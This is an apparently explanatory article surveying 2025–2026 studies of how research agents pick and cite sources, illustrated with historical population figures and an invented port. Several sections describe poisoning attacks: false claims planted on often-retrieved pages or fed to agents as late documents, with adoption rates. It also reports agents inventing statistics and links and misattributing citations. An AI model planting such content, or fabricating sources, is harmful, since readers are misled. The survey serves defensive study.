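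An agent should doubt a figure only after it has searched for supporting evidence and failed to find it. It should be able to name the record it looked for, where it looked, and what was missing. Even then, a failed search usually justifies "unverified" rather than "false", particularly when the agent can search only the web and the records are in archives. A model told to be "extremely skeptical" can comply by writing a sentence that sounds skeptical, without opening a single document. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts".

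## Experiments on what agents retrieve and believe

Web pages alone can't show whether an agent would choose the "1917 census" of Baghdad over a better-described estimate. Several teams have tested this kind of choice in experiments where they either controlled which pages the model saw or knew the right answer in advance. Most used consumer advice or invented claims, and one used survey results and national statistics from roughly the past fifty years. None used century-old population figures.

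### The same pages keep coming back

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) put 176 questions to five research agents. The questions fell into 11 groups, each on one topic, such as cancelling a cable subscription or choosing antivirus software. STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink are open systems, so the researchers could log every page their searches returned. The other two agents were commercial products from Google and OpenAI, and the researchers could see only the pages cited in their finished reports. They counted eight platforms as user-generated content (pages the public can write or edit), including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia.

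| Agent | Pages counted | Total | User-generated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | retrieved | 2,200 | 368 | 16.7% |
| STORM | retrieved | 5,007 | 935 | 18.7% |
| OmniThink | retrieved | 1,043 | 244 | 23.4% |
| Gemini Deep Research | cited | 5,157 | 623 | 12.1% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | cited | 748 | 3 | 0.4% |

The last two rows count something different from the first three. User-generated pages made up 17 to 19 percent of the open agents' citations, which is the fairer comparison for Gemini's 12.1 percent. OpenAI's 0.4 percent is much lower but hard to interpret, because its agent cited only about four pages per report and may have read forum threads that it didn't cite.

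The researchers also measured each page's *recurrence*, the fraction of related questions for which an agent's searches return that page. Suppose a user asks five questions about Marenza, the invented port, such as how many Greeks lived there and when they left. If the searches return an encyclopedia's page on Marenza for four of the questions, the page's recurrence is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. If they return the consul's report for one, the report's recurrence is 0.2. In the real data, OmniThink's searches returned one YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group comparing products, a recurrence of 1.

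Some of this overlap is unsurprising, because many questions in a group were rewordings of one another. But people also reword a question to double-check an answer. If someone asks about Marenza in five ways and gets the same number four times, all four answers may come from the same encyclopedia page.

An error on a page that agents retrieve often can reach many reports. Zhang and colleagues simulated this, without changing the live web, by adding a short false claim to the user-generated page retrieved most often in each group. Between 22 and 37 percent of all reports repeated the claim. Co-STORM retrieved the altered page in 60.6 percent of runs and repeated the claim in 50.6 percent of those, so the claim appeared in about 31 percent of its reports overall. If an agent retrieved an encyclopedia page in 80 percent of runs and repeated an incorrect figure from it in half of those, the error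 would reach 40 percent of reports.

Filters did not reliably catch the added text in either the pages or the reports. The altered reports resembled their clean versions more closely than two clean reports on the same topic resembled each other. A wrong population figure would probably be even harder to detect this way, since it may change only two digits.

The shares in the table depend heavily on the topic. Zhang and colleagues chose subjects on which people often consult forums, but even among these, STORM's searches returned 48 recurring user-generated pages about cancelling cable service and only one about weight-loss supplements. Reddit supplied more than half of each open agent's user-generated pages. Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora together supplied less than 2 percent of everything the agents retrieved, so this experiment provides little evidence about Wikipedia.

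AI search engines cite a different mix of sources for political questions. *VoteGEO-Bench* (2026) found that when four of them answered questions about a 2026 Japanese election, 46 to 61 percent of their citations were to the press and 1.4 to 3 percent were to independent institutions. Questions about Ottoman Baghdad would presumably bring up more encyclopedias and fewer Reddit threads than either study found, but neither measured that.

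### One false document

A wrong page does harm only if the agent accepts its claims. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a system called MisKnow-Agent to test whether agents do. They took 100 research tasks from an existing benchmark, devised a false conclusion for each, and prepared documents that supported it. They added these documents to the agents' private search results without publishing them on the web. They counted a report as adopting the false conclusion only if the report endorsed it, not if it only quoted or rebutted it.

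One task asked how to model an electric field around a catalyst. The false answer recommended a nonexistent feature of a chemistry program. Supposedly, the feature improved accuracy by 17.3 percent and 92 percent of research groups had adopted it. Every false conclusion came with invented numbers like these, so the experiment can't show whether the numbers made the claims more convincing.

No report reached the false conclusion without the documents. With one document, an average of 54.7 percent of reports did, across two open agents that each ran on three models. The average rose to 59.5 percent with two documents and 61 percent with three, but did not rise further with more. Gemini Deep Research, which received the documents as local files alongside its normal web search, reached the false conclusion in 27 percent of reports with one document and 54 percent with three.

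The highest adoption rate, 85.5 percent, comes from a separate test of timing with up to three documents per run. It occurred when the documents arrived after the last search, just before the agent wrote its report. Adoption averaged 40.5 percent when the documents arrived in the first search and 44.2 percent when they could appear in later searches. The 85.5 percent should be compared with these two rates, not with the 54.7 percent for a single document.

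Timing could matter because later searches may return pages that contradict an early document, and the agent may drop that document when condensing its notes. A document found in the last search has no later results to contradict it. The two open agents' results fit this explanation. WebThinker condenses what it reads and drafts its report section by section, while DeerFlow passes documents along more directly. When the documents came first, WebThinker adopted the false conclusion in 27.7 percent of reports, compared with 53.3 percent for DeerFlow. WebThinker lost this advantage when the documents came last, with a rate of 87.7 percent compared with DeerFlow's 83.3 percent.

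Some runs in the middle condition may never have retrieved the documents, which appeared only if they matched one of the agent's searches. This could explain part of the gap between the middle and late conditions. The first-search condition doesn't have this problem, and adoption there was still less than half the late rate.

For a population share, the risk depends on which number the agent looks up last. If it finds the figure of 9,000 Greeks early and searches for Marenza's total population just before writing, it scrutinizes the total least.

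Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with search access had all judged misleading. Three of those models also ran the agents that then adopted the documents' conclusions. These three models could recognize the documents as false when asked to check them, but often didn't check while doing research.

Two defenses reduced how often DeerFlow adopted the false conclusion, but neither eliminated the problem. With no defense, DeerFlow adopted it in 60 to 76 percent of reports, depending on the model. Instructions to treat retrieved pages as unverified lowered the rate to between 37 and 57 percent, and a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim lowered it to between 20 and 58 percent. For one model, using both defenses gave a rate of 62 percent, slightly worse than either alone. The checking agent searched the same pool of pages, so it may have found the false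 documents again and treated them as support. An agent that checks a much-copied historical figure with another web search runs the same risk.

### Numbers from the recent past

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to historical statistics. The questions all had numerical answers, and many concerned a particular past year, such as the share of Americans who thought of God as a judge in 1973 or the number of pupils per teacher in Angola in 1984. A model answered from memory, was shown a number attributed to a named news website, and answered again. The number was the true value multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. Errors of this size occur in historical statistics. Mistaking people tried for people executed can double a death toll, and a census that registered mainly men can halve a population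 estimate.

The researchers used 132 news websites with known reliability ratings and ran almost 670,000 trials on 13 models. A model that weighed sources sensibly would change its answer more for a reliable website than for an unreliable one. These models did so in 51 or 52 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent by chance. A website's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, but both effects were tiny.

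Models that started with a wrong answer moved away from the truth slightly more often than toward it (22.1 against 21.3 percent of all trials), partly because most of the claims in the experiment were false. Models differed more in how often they kept a correct answer when a website contradicted it. GPT-5 kept it 92 percent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 53 percent. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so current models may do better, but among the models tested, newer and larger ones were no better at weighing reliability.

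When the researchers asked the models to rate the websites' reliability before answering, the ratings correlated moderately with the real ones (0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The answers then depended somewhat more on reliability.

The models were also 93 percent more accurate about members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, than about other countries, and 19 percent more accurate about years after 1993 than about earlier ones. They made the best use of outside claims on the kinds of question they already answered well. If that pattern holds for earlier periods, an agent researching Baghdad in 1908 would need a good source more than one researching the United States in 1860, but would be worse at recognizing a good source when it found one.

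### Which source wins when pages disagree

Early experiments found that models were influenced mostly by how obviously a page addressed the question. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models of that period pairs of web pages that disagreed on questions such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. Adding scientific references or a neutral tone to a page had little effect and sometimes made the models less likely to adopt its answer.

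This would favor the COJS page about Baghdad, whose title names the census and whose only sentence gives the number. Lorimer's gazetteer describes an entire region, and its population figures are a small part of a long entry.

Wan and colleagues did not show the models the pages' web addresses. A later study, *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026), gave 12 models articles with the same content under different publishers' names and asked which was better. Many of the models, particularly the larger ones, had strong and similar preferences among publishers. These preferences largely persisted when the researchers told the models to ignore the source.

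Some of these preferences were sensible. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time for health papers and 19 percent of the time for computer vision papers. But they didn't always recognize a source under another name. One small model preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80 percent of comparisons when given its name and 53 percent when given its X handle. Models might likewise fail to recognize a scanned census if its web address is only a catalogue number.

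Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, found similar preferences in agents that ran their own searches for products, hotels and scholarly papers. They compared pairs of results in which one met one more of the user's requirements than the other, and counted the cases where the agent picked only one. When the worse result came from a preferred website and the better one from a disfavored website, agents picked the worse one 68 percent of the time. With the websites reversed, they picked it 2 percent of the time. (Both figures are medians across models and types of search.)

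When Song and colleagues swapped the website names on scholarly results without changing the text, agents picked the same result 9 to 21 percentage points more often under a preferred name. Agents also used a website's reputation to fill in missing information. When a product page gave no price, some justified choosing it on the grounds that the seller was usually cheap. Similarly, if a page on a respected history website doesn't specify what area a figure covers, an agent might assume it covers the whole city.

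The most relevant evidence for the "1917 census" comes from *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026). The study tested 13 open models on fictional people, places and organizations from an existing dataset, so the models could not know the answers. It altered single facts to create pairs of conflicting tables, then showed each model both tables, credited to different kinds of source. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and preferred both to private individuals and social media accounts.

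That order is reasonable when sources are labeled correctly, but the "1917 census" is probably mislabeled. A model with these preferences would probably still choose it over the blog's more careful account.

Schuster and colleagues compared what models said about the credibility of sources with how they resolved conflicts between sources. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the two clearly contradicted each other. An agent's statement that it relies on primary sources is therefore weak evidence that it does.

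### Copies against authority

Repetition can override models' preference for official sources. When Schuster and colleagues showed two copies of a table from social media and one conflicting table from a government agency, all 13 models switched to the social media answer. When the copies were credited to two different accounts, the models' support for that answer changed by an average of 34 percentage points. When both were credited to the same account, it changed by 30 points, although the second copy added no evidence. A single table that named both accounts as its source changed support by only 6 points. The models responded mainly to seeing the text twice and hardly at all to the number of accounts behind it.

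Instructions to ignore simple repetition reduced the effect but usually didn't restore the original preference for the government. Further training of one small model, combined with instructions to consider credibility, removed 78 to 79 percent of the effect.

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) mixed false product recommendations into real search results on health, finance, law and consumer technology. In a test on one model, Gemini 3 Flash, adding more copies from a single source made almost no difference to how often the agent endorsed the false recommendation, but going from one to three apparently separate sources roughly doubled the rate. These results differ somewhat from those of the MisKnow-Agent experiment, in which additional documents had little effect on the open agents and a large effect on Gemini Deep Research.

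These results don't settle whether seeing the same page twice would sway an agent. Schuster and colleagues made models choose between two equally plausible facts about invented subjects, so even a weak cue could decide the answer. The agents in the other studies had real pages to compare. But copied historical figures usually appear on different websites, as with the six travel sites in the Marenza example, and repetition across different websites increased acceptance in the tests by both Schuster and colleagues and Chen and colleagues.

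Results also depend heavily on the model. Across all of Chen and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed a false recommendation, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 31.4 percent of cases. But in a small additional test with no false pages, Claude's caution led it to wrongly reject a real program or its add-ons in eight of ten cases. An agent that resists every planted claim may still doubt a well-documented one, as Grok did.

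### From planted claims to honest mistakes

Search engines return the same pages for related questions whether or not whoever wrote them was honest. A page with a wrong number that an encyclopedia editor copied in good faith should therefore recur in an agent's searches, as a page with a false claim planted by a researcher does. *SafeSearch* (2025) reports that unreliable websites turn up in ordinary search results, without anyone planting them, and can change an agent's answer.

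The 54.7 percent adoption rate reported by Zhu and colleagues can't be taken as the chance that an agent will repeat a wrong historical figure it finds. Their documents imitated papers, news articles, blogs and social media posts, but not encyclopedia entries, and adoption varied greatly with style. It was 61 percent for papers and 37.5 percent for social media posts.

Honest errors could be easier to catch than planted claims in one respect. Few pages contradict a planted claim about a nonexistent software feature, but a search for the Jewish share of Baghdad's population returns a quarter, a third and 40 percent. An agent that sees all three has a reason to investigate. Honest writers also sometimes include a caveat, and they aren't trying to persuade a machine.

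Honest errors are harder to deal with in other respects. They have often had decades to spread, so more copies exist, and a model may have learned the number in training. The agents in the MisKnow-Agent experiment never reached the false conclusion on their own, but a model could write, without opening a page, that nine million witches died.

Honest errors can also be impossible to confirm. Zhu and colleagues used only conclusions they could show to be false, either because authoritative evidence contradicted them or because a complete record proved that the thing described didn't exist. They included nothing like the Baghdad yearbook's figure of 80,000 Jews, and none of these experiments tests whether an agent would report such a figure as unverified.

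### The case for user-generated pages

Zhang and colleagues tried blocking all forums and wikis in Co-STORM and concluded that this made the reports worse, though the average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The agent didn't search for replacements, so it used 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5. A model scored the reports on coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, but not accuracy, so the scores don't show whether blocking these sites made the reports more or less accurate.

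The better reason to keep these pages is that they sometimes contain information that is hard to find elsewhere. Customers who have cancelled a cable subscription may describe the process more candidly than the company does. For historical statistics, amateurs often transcribe records that no institution has put online, and a Wikipedia footnote may be the quickest way to find a primary source.

Judging a figure by how hard it was to publish is also risky. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) sorts the sources that AI search engines cite on political questions by how hard they are to publish in. This is a sensible way to estimate how easily someone could plant a claim, but a poor guide to where a number came from. Although a major newspaper is much harder to publish in than a blog, the blog post gave a better account of the source of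 the figure of 80,000 Jews in Baghdad than the newspaper article did. An agent that blocked blogs would have missed the best lead to the figure's origin.

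## Audits of the citations in agents' reports

Audits of citation support start from finished reports. Auditors don't plant false pages, so their results show how often agents misreport ordinary ones.

In May 2026, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers published *Cited but Not Verified*, a study of 14 models that used a pool of 130 research questions. They gave each model web search and told it how to format its citations. A program then split each report into sentences, paired each sentence with its links, and fetched the linked pages.

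Every pair went through three tests. Suppose a report states that 25 percent of Marenza, the invented port, was Greek in 1904, and links to a history of the harbour that never mentions Greeks:

- Does the link open? The program tries the address, and here it works.
- Is the page on the topic of the claim? A language model decides, and a page about Marenza would probably pass.
- Does the page support the claim? The model compares facts, numbers and dates with the page. This citation fails, because the 25 percent isn't there.

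| Model (results from May 2026) | Link opens | Page on topic | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open model) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

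All 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored at least 94 percent on the first test and over 80 percent on the second, but only 39 to 77 percent on the third. A reader who clicks a link and sees a page about the right city has repeated only the first two tests, which agents usually pass. Newer models weren't consistently better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Sonnet 4.5.

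The three open models produced a cited report for only 17 to 40 percent of questions. The success rates of all 14 models are multiples of one-thirtieth, so each model was probably tested on 30 questions rather than the full 130. If so, the 51 percent support score of Pixtral Large, which succeeded on 16.7 percent of questions, comes from five reports.

### How much depends on the checker

The support scores are less precise than their decimal places imply, because a language model assigned them. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judging model by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand, which is a small sample for a comparison of 14 models.

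A different judge could have produced very different scores. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (July 2026), Goo, Kim and colleagues ran five automated checkers on the same answers about scientific papers, written by open models. The most lenient checker called about 3 percent of citations unsupported, and the strictest about 18 percent. The strictest recognized only a quarter of the claims that people had marked as supported, so many of its extra objections were false alarms. When one checker flagged a citation, another accepted it 60 to 80 percent of the time.

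Audit results also depend on how much of the source the checker is given. For the topic test, Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. They don't mention a cut for the support test, but if they used the shortened text there too, the support scores are too low. Goo and colleagues found that checking only the beginning of a passage made the rate of unsupported citations appear several times higher. This error is especially likely with old statistics, because the relevant table may be many pages into a gazetteer or census volume.

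The program that pairs sentences with links can also create failures, because it applies a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. If a report describes Marenza's harbour, then its grain trade, and then gives the number of Greeks followed by a link, the program tests all three sentences against that link, even though the writer may have meant it only for the number.

The support test gives a score of 0 when the page contradicts the claim, lacks it, or leaves the judge uncertain. These are different problems for someone correcting a historical figure. If the claim is 25 percent and the page gives 15, the number needs checking, but if the page gives no number, 25 percent may be right and only need a better citation. The test is also lenient, because a claim that is merely "consistent" with the page can pass. Some of these weaknesses raise the scores and others lower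 them, so the true support rates are hard to determine.

A checker scores each citation for how likely the page is to support the claim. Goo and colleagues suggest using examples that people have labelled to choose the threshold for flagging a citation. Suppose an auditor has 99 citations known to be unsupported and wants to catch 90 percent of such errors. The auditor ranks them from lowest score to highest, takes the score in position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, and flags every new citation with that score or lower. This catches at least 90 percent of new errors on average, if they resemble the labelled ones.

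That condition is hard to meet. A threshold set to catch 90 percent of easy errors, in which the passage came from elsewhere in the same paper, caught only 37 percent of a harder set labelled by people, in which the passage was on topic but didn't support the specific claim. A hard case would be a page about Greeks in Marenza that gives a different number, or gives the same number for a different area.

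### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also limited how many tool calls (searches, page visits and the like) two models could make before writing:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
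| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4's support rate fell 62 percentage points from the first row to the last, and Claude's fell 22. The average drop was about 42 percentage points, not 42 percent as the paper describes it. Relative to their starting rates, GPT-5.4 fell 79 percent and Claude 28 percent. Most of GPT-5.4's decline came in two steps, from 2 to 10 calls and from 100 to 150.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. An agent that has read two pages can easily keep track of which one gave a number, but after dozens it may credit a fact to the wrong page or merge two similar facts into a claim that neither page makes. The other two tests fit this explanation. Both models stayed above 92 percent on working links and relevant pages at every depth, so they were still finding suitable pages even as they reported their contents less accurately.

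Another possible explanation is that agents that search more write longer reports with more specific claims, which are harder to support. Almost any history of the town would support "Marenza had a large Greek community", but "9,000 of 36,000 inhabitants in 1904" needs a page with those numbers. The experiment didn't hold the claims constant, so it can't distinguish the effect of overload from the effect of more specific claims.

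The samples may also have been small. Onweller and colleagues don't report how many citations they checked at each depth, but Claude's scores at 50 calls could come from as few as 49 citations, and its 80 percent at two calls from as few as five. With 49 citations, chance can move a score by about 14 points either way. GPT-5.4's drop is probably too large to be chance, but that is less certain for Claude's.

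Even so, the result suggests a drawback to having agents check historical figures. Tracing a number to a census or yearbook takes more searches, and the extra searches may make the rest of the report less faithful to its sources unless the agent reopens each page before citing it.

### Links to pages that never existed

Whether a link works is the easiest of the three tests to pass, but older agents often failed it. In April 2026, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch published an audit that looked only at links, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. If a link didn't open, they searched for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If they found an archived copy, they counted the page as real but offline. Otherwise, they counted it as invented.

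| System (models from 2024 and 2025) | Links | Didn't open | Not archived ("invented") | Archived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |

By this measure, 3 to 13 percent of links across ten systems were invented, and 5 to 18 percent didn't open. None of GPT-4o's dead links had an archived copy. Rao and colleagues think such a model may be composing addresses it hasn't visited. About two-thirds of OpenAI Deep Research's dead links had once existed, which suggests it found those pages through an out-of-date search index.

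They also report that research agents invented 10.7 percent of their links, compared with 4.8 percent for models that only ran a quick search. This comparison is misleading because Gemini supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links, and the only other agent, OpenAI's, invented links at a lower rate than the quick-search average.

The Wayback Machine hasn't archived every page, so some links without a copy were probably real. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this but still call their rates a lower bound, mainly because they left out pages that block automated visitors. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), a September study that used the same test, describes unarchived links as only likely to be invented. This uncertainty could matter for historical sources, because a library's address for one scanned page of a yearbook may never have been archived. If it wasn't,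 and the library later reorganizes its website, the test will count a genuine citation of a primary source as invented.

In a separate set of 168,021 links from three 2025 models, the share that didn't open ranged from 5.4 percent in business to 11.4 percent in theology, with classical studies also among the worst subjects. More links didn't mean greater reliability. GPT-5.1 gave 46 links per question and 8.5 percent of them failed, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 11 and 4.2 percent failed.

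Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues let three models check their links with a tool and revise their answers, the share of links confirmed as broken fell from between 5 and 16 percent to under 1 percent. The tool couldn't classify another 10 to 20 percent, mostly because of paywalls and blocked access. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected. By May 2026, Onweller and colleagues had found only one failed link among 2,159 from a newer model, GPT-5.4, but more than half of its citations still failed the support test.

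### Wrong page, or no page at all

If a cited page lacks a claim, the evidence may be on another page that the agent read. *DeepTRACE*, an audit by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, checked for this by comparing each statement in a report with every source the report listed. The audit used two grids per report, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid marks which sources the report cites for a statement, and the other marks which sources support it.

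In the paper's example, a report makes seven citations. Four of them match the second grid, which marks the sources that support each statement, so the report's citation accuracy is 4 ÷ 7, or 57 percent. The grid has ten marks, so the report made only four of the ten citations that its sources would have supported. If a statement's row in the grid is empty, no listed source supports it.

The audit tested nine public systems on 303 questions, with results as of 27 August 2025. Citation accuracy for deep research products ranged from about 40 to 80 percent. GPT-5's product was the most accurate, at 79.1 percent, and 12.5 percent of its relevant statements had no support in any listed source. Accuracy for Gemini's product is 50.3 percent in the table but 40.3 percent in the text, and 53.6 percent of its relevant statements were unsupported.

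The worst results look doubtful. Supposedly, 97.5 percent of the relevant statements from Perplexity's product were unsupported, but 58 percent of its citations were accurate. Its average report had about seven relevant statements and six citations, so three or four citations per report were accurate. Nearly all of them would have to belong to statements that the judge, GPT-5, had called irrelevant, a category meant for introductions and closing remarks. GPT-5 also agreed only moderately with human checkers on whether statements were supported (a correlation of 0.62).

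GPT-5 scored 79 percent here, while Onweller and colleagues found 39 to 59 percent for OpenAI's models nine months later. This gap doesn't show that OpenAI's citations got worse, because one audit tested a finished product and the other ran models in the auditors' own agent. The audits also used different questions and different judges.

### Finding the step where an error enters

Neither audit can show how a bad citation came about. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (first published in January 2026), Zhan, Fan and colleagues introduced DeepHalluBench, a test that follows an agent through its rounds of planning, searching and summarizing. They reconstructed these rounds from what each product shows its users, then split the text into individual claims and actions.

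If the cited pages don't support a claim, it is then checked against everything the agent retrieved. The error is misattribution if another page supports the claim, and fabrication if none does. This is close to the difference between an unsupported figure and a hallucinated one.

Zhan and colleagues found that, across six agents, 10 to 15 percent of claims were fabrications and 7 to 21 percent were misattributions. Their questions were unusually hard. They chose 75 of the 100 because two other agents had made many errors on them, and altered the remaining 25 so that they had no answer. Salesforce's open agent had one of the lower fabrication rates, at 10.6 percent, but the highest misattribution rate, at 21.4 percent.

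For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57 percent of the errors that led to later errors occurred in the first third of the research. For example, a wrong population total recorded early could be used in several later calculations. But errors rarely spread this way in the agents' plans, where under 2 percent of steps relied on an earlier hallucination.

The agents also made more use of pages they found early and information that appeared repeatedly. Zhan and colleagues grouped similar passages and compared large and small groups of similar relevance. Agents ignored 84 percent of the small groups and 74 percent of the large ones. A consul's report that exists as one scan would form a small group, while an encyclopedia's figure copied across travel sites would form a large one. In the MisKnow-Agent experiment, by contrast, false documents had the most influence when they arrived last, but that experiment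 counted the conclusions that agents adopted, while DeepHalluBench measured how much retrieved text they used throughout the search.

The 25 unanswerable questions are the closest these audits come to testing unverifiable figures. Gemini identified none of them as unanswerable, Grok 8 percent, OpenAI 28 percent and Perplexity 32 percent. Qwen and Salesforce identified 72 and 80 percent, but they answered none of the 25 comparable questions that did have answers, so they seem to have given up easily rather than detected that a record was missing.

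In August, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors more precisely in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, using three open systems whose internal messages they could read. In such systems, a "searcher" condenses web pages, a "researcher" writes notes from them, and an "orchestrator" assembles the report, each as a separate run of a language model. Hirsch and colleagues compared what each one wrote with what it had received, and traced faulty sentences back to where they first went wrong.

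Citations supported 58.7 percent of the claims made by Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5 percent of MS-Agent's and 7.1 percent of TrajectoryKit's. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of web pages, which helps explain its low score. TrajectoryKit used a small model throughout, and its orchestrator repeatedly invented precise statistics and attached them to sources that didn't contain them.

The orchestrator introduced 84.7 percent of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. The researcher made mistakes in 71 percent of its sampled sentences, compared with 31 percent for the orchestrator, but many of the researcher's sentences never reached the report. About 70 percent of the orchestrator's errors were lost or incomplete citations, and the rest were hallucinations.

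Copying a passage from a single page was the safest step and went wrong 3.8 percent of the time. Summaries of several pages at once went wrong 62 percent of the time. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave the orchestrator the copied passages instead of the researcher's notes, and the share of supported claims rose from 64.5 to 69.7 percent on a set of 50 questions. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information gave almost the same result. Both gains are smaller than the margin of error and may be due to chance, but the first change makes sense for numbers because a copied sentence is more likely than a note such as "Marenza 25% Greek" to keep the qualifier "inside the walls" beside the 25 percent. The audit covered citations in running text but not in tables, where many reports put their statistics.

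### Primary sources, and newer models

*DRACO* (2026) comes closest of these audits to checking where a figure originated. The search company Perplexity published it in February, with 100 tasks based on its users' requests. Each task has about 39 criteria, written by experts. About half of the criteria check specific facts, and roughly five per task concern citations, usually whether the report cites the right primary sources. An agent that takes a company's revenue from a news article could therefore lose points even if the article supports the number.

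Citation quality scores ranged from 42.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 64.6 percent for Perplexity's own product running on Opus 4.6. Perplexity had an interest in this result, although it sent tasks back for revision when its product scored above 90 percent. The product's overall score was 70.5 percent when Gemini 3 Pro was the judge and 50.4 percent when GPT-5.2 was, but it ranked first with both.

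All the models in these audits predate mid-2026. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) graded newer ones in November, testing nine systems on 40 questions. On a 100-point scale for evidence, ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6 scored 86.1, Kimi K3 76.6, Claude Opus 5 69.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash 46.1 and Qwen 3.8 Max 39.6. LongCat, from the Chinese company Meituan, scored 83.6, but several of the researchers work for the company.

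These scores combine ratings of source quality and support with comparisons between reports, so 86.1 doesn't mean that 86 percent of GPT-6's citations held up. The automated grader's judgments matched people's least often on evidence, in 59 percent of comparisons. When Wu and colleagues left the results of source checks out of the scoring, the grader still matched people's overall preferences in 69 of 80 cases. A high overall ranking is therefore weak evidence that a report's citations are sound.

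### A faithful citation of a wrong figure

The Jewish Virtual Library says Jews made up 25 percent of Baghdad's population in 1889, though its own numbers work out to 19 percent. If an agent copies the 25 percent and links to the encyclopedia, the link opens, the page is on topic, and it supports the claim word for word. Rao and colleagues would count the link as live, and DeepTRACE would count the citation as accurate. DeepHalluBench would find neither fabrication nor misattribution, and Hirsch and colleagues would trace the number to a web page and find no part of the system at fault.

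DRACO could catch the error only if an expert had written the correct share into the criteria or required an earlier source. Goo and colleagues tested whether their checker could judge conclusions as well as citations. On 843 questions about medical studies, its verdicts matched the correct answers barely more often than expected by chance. Judging whether a claim is true requires other tools, which look for evidence beyond the cited page.

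An agent could even do worse in an audit by correcting the encyclopedia's mistake. If it recalculated the share as 19 percent and cited the same page, a checker would find 25 percent there and might well mark the correct figure as unsupported.

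## Automated fact-checkers: what they catch and what they miss

Fact-checking programs look for evidence beyond the page a report cites. Most follow a method that Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 with FActScore, which splits a text into single facts and counts how many Wikipedia supports. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published a year later, searches Google for each fact and judges it from the returned snippets.

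Suppose a report states that 9,000 of the 36,000 inhabitants of Marenza, the invented port, were Greek in 1904. A checker would typically take these steps:

- Split the sentence into claims that can stand alone: Marenza had 36,000 inhabitants in 1904, and 9,000 of them were Greek.
- Search for evidence on each claim.
- Judge each claim as supported, contradicted or undecided.
- Correct or delete the claims that failed. (Not every checker does this.)

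Splitting a claim into parts makes it easier to search for, but it can hide an error in a population share. Each part of the mismatched 15 percent figure for Marenza would pass, because the consul's count and the 1914 district total are both genuine and the division is correct. The basic method doesn't require the two counts to cover the same place and year.

### How often experts miss an error

To measure a checker, researchers need claims they already know to be true or false, and they usually ask experts to judge them. In *DeepFact* (March 2026), Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues tested the experts first. They recruited PhD students in five fields, including public health and control theory, and had research agents write reports on questions from each student's specialty. Among the claims the students judged, the researchers hid 143 that they already knew to be true or false, including 120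 they had made false by altering sentences from the reports.

One alteration more than tripled a rate, a kind of error familiar to readers of old statistics. It changed the frequency of antibiotic resistance genes in farm soil from about one per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300.

Without help, the students judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly, or 60.8 percent. Most of these claims were false, so the score mainly reflects how often the students noticed a planted error. If they judged all 23 true claims correctly, they caught 64 of the 120 false ones, or 53 percent.

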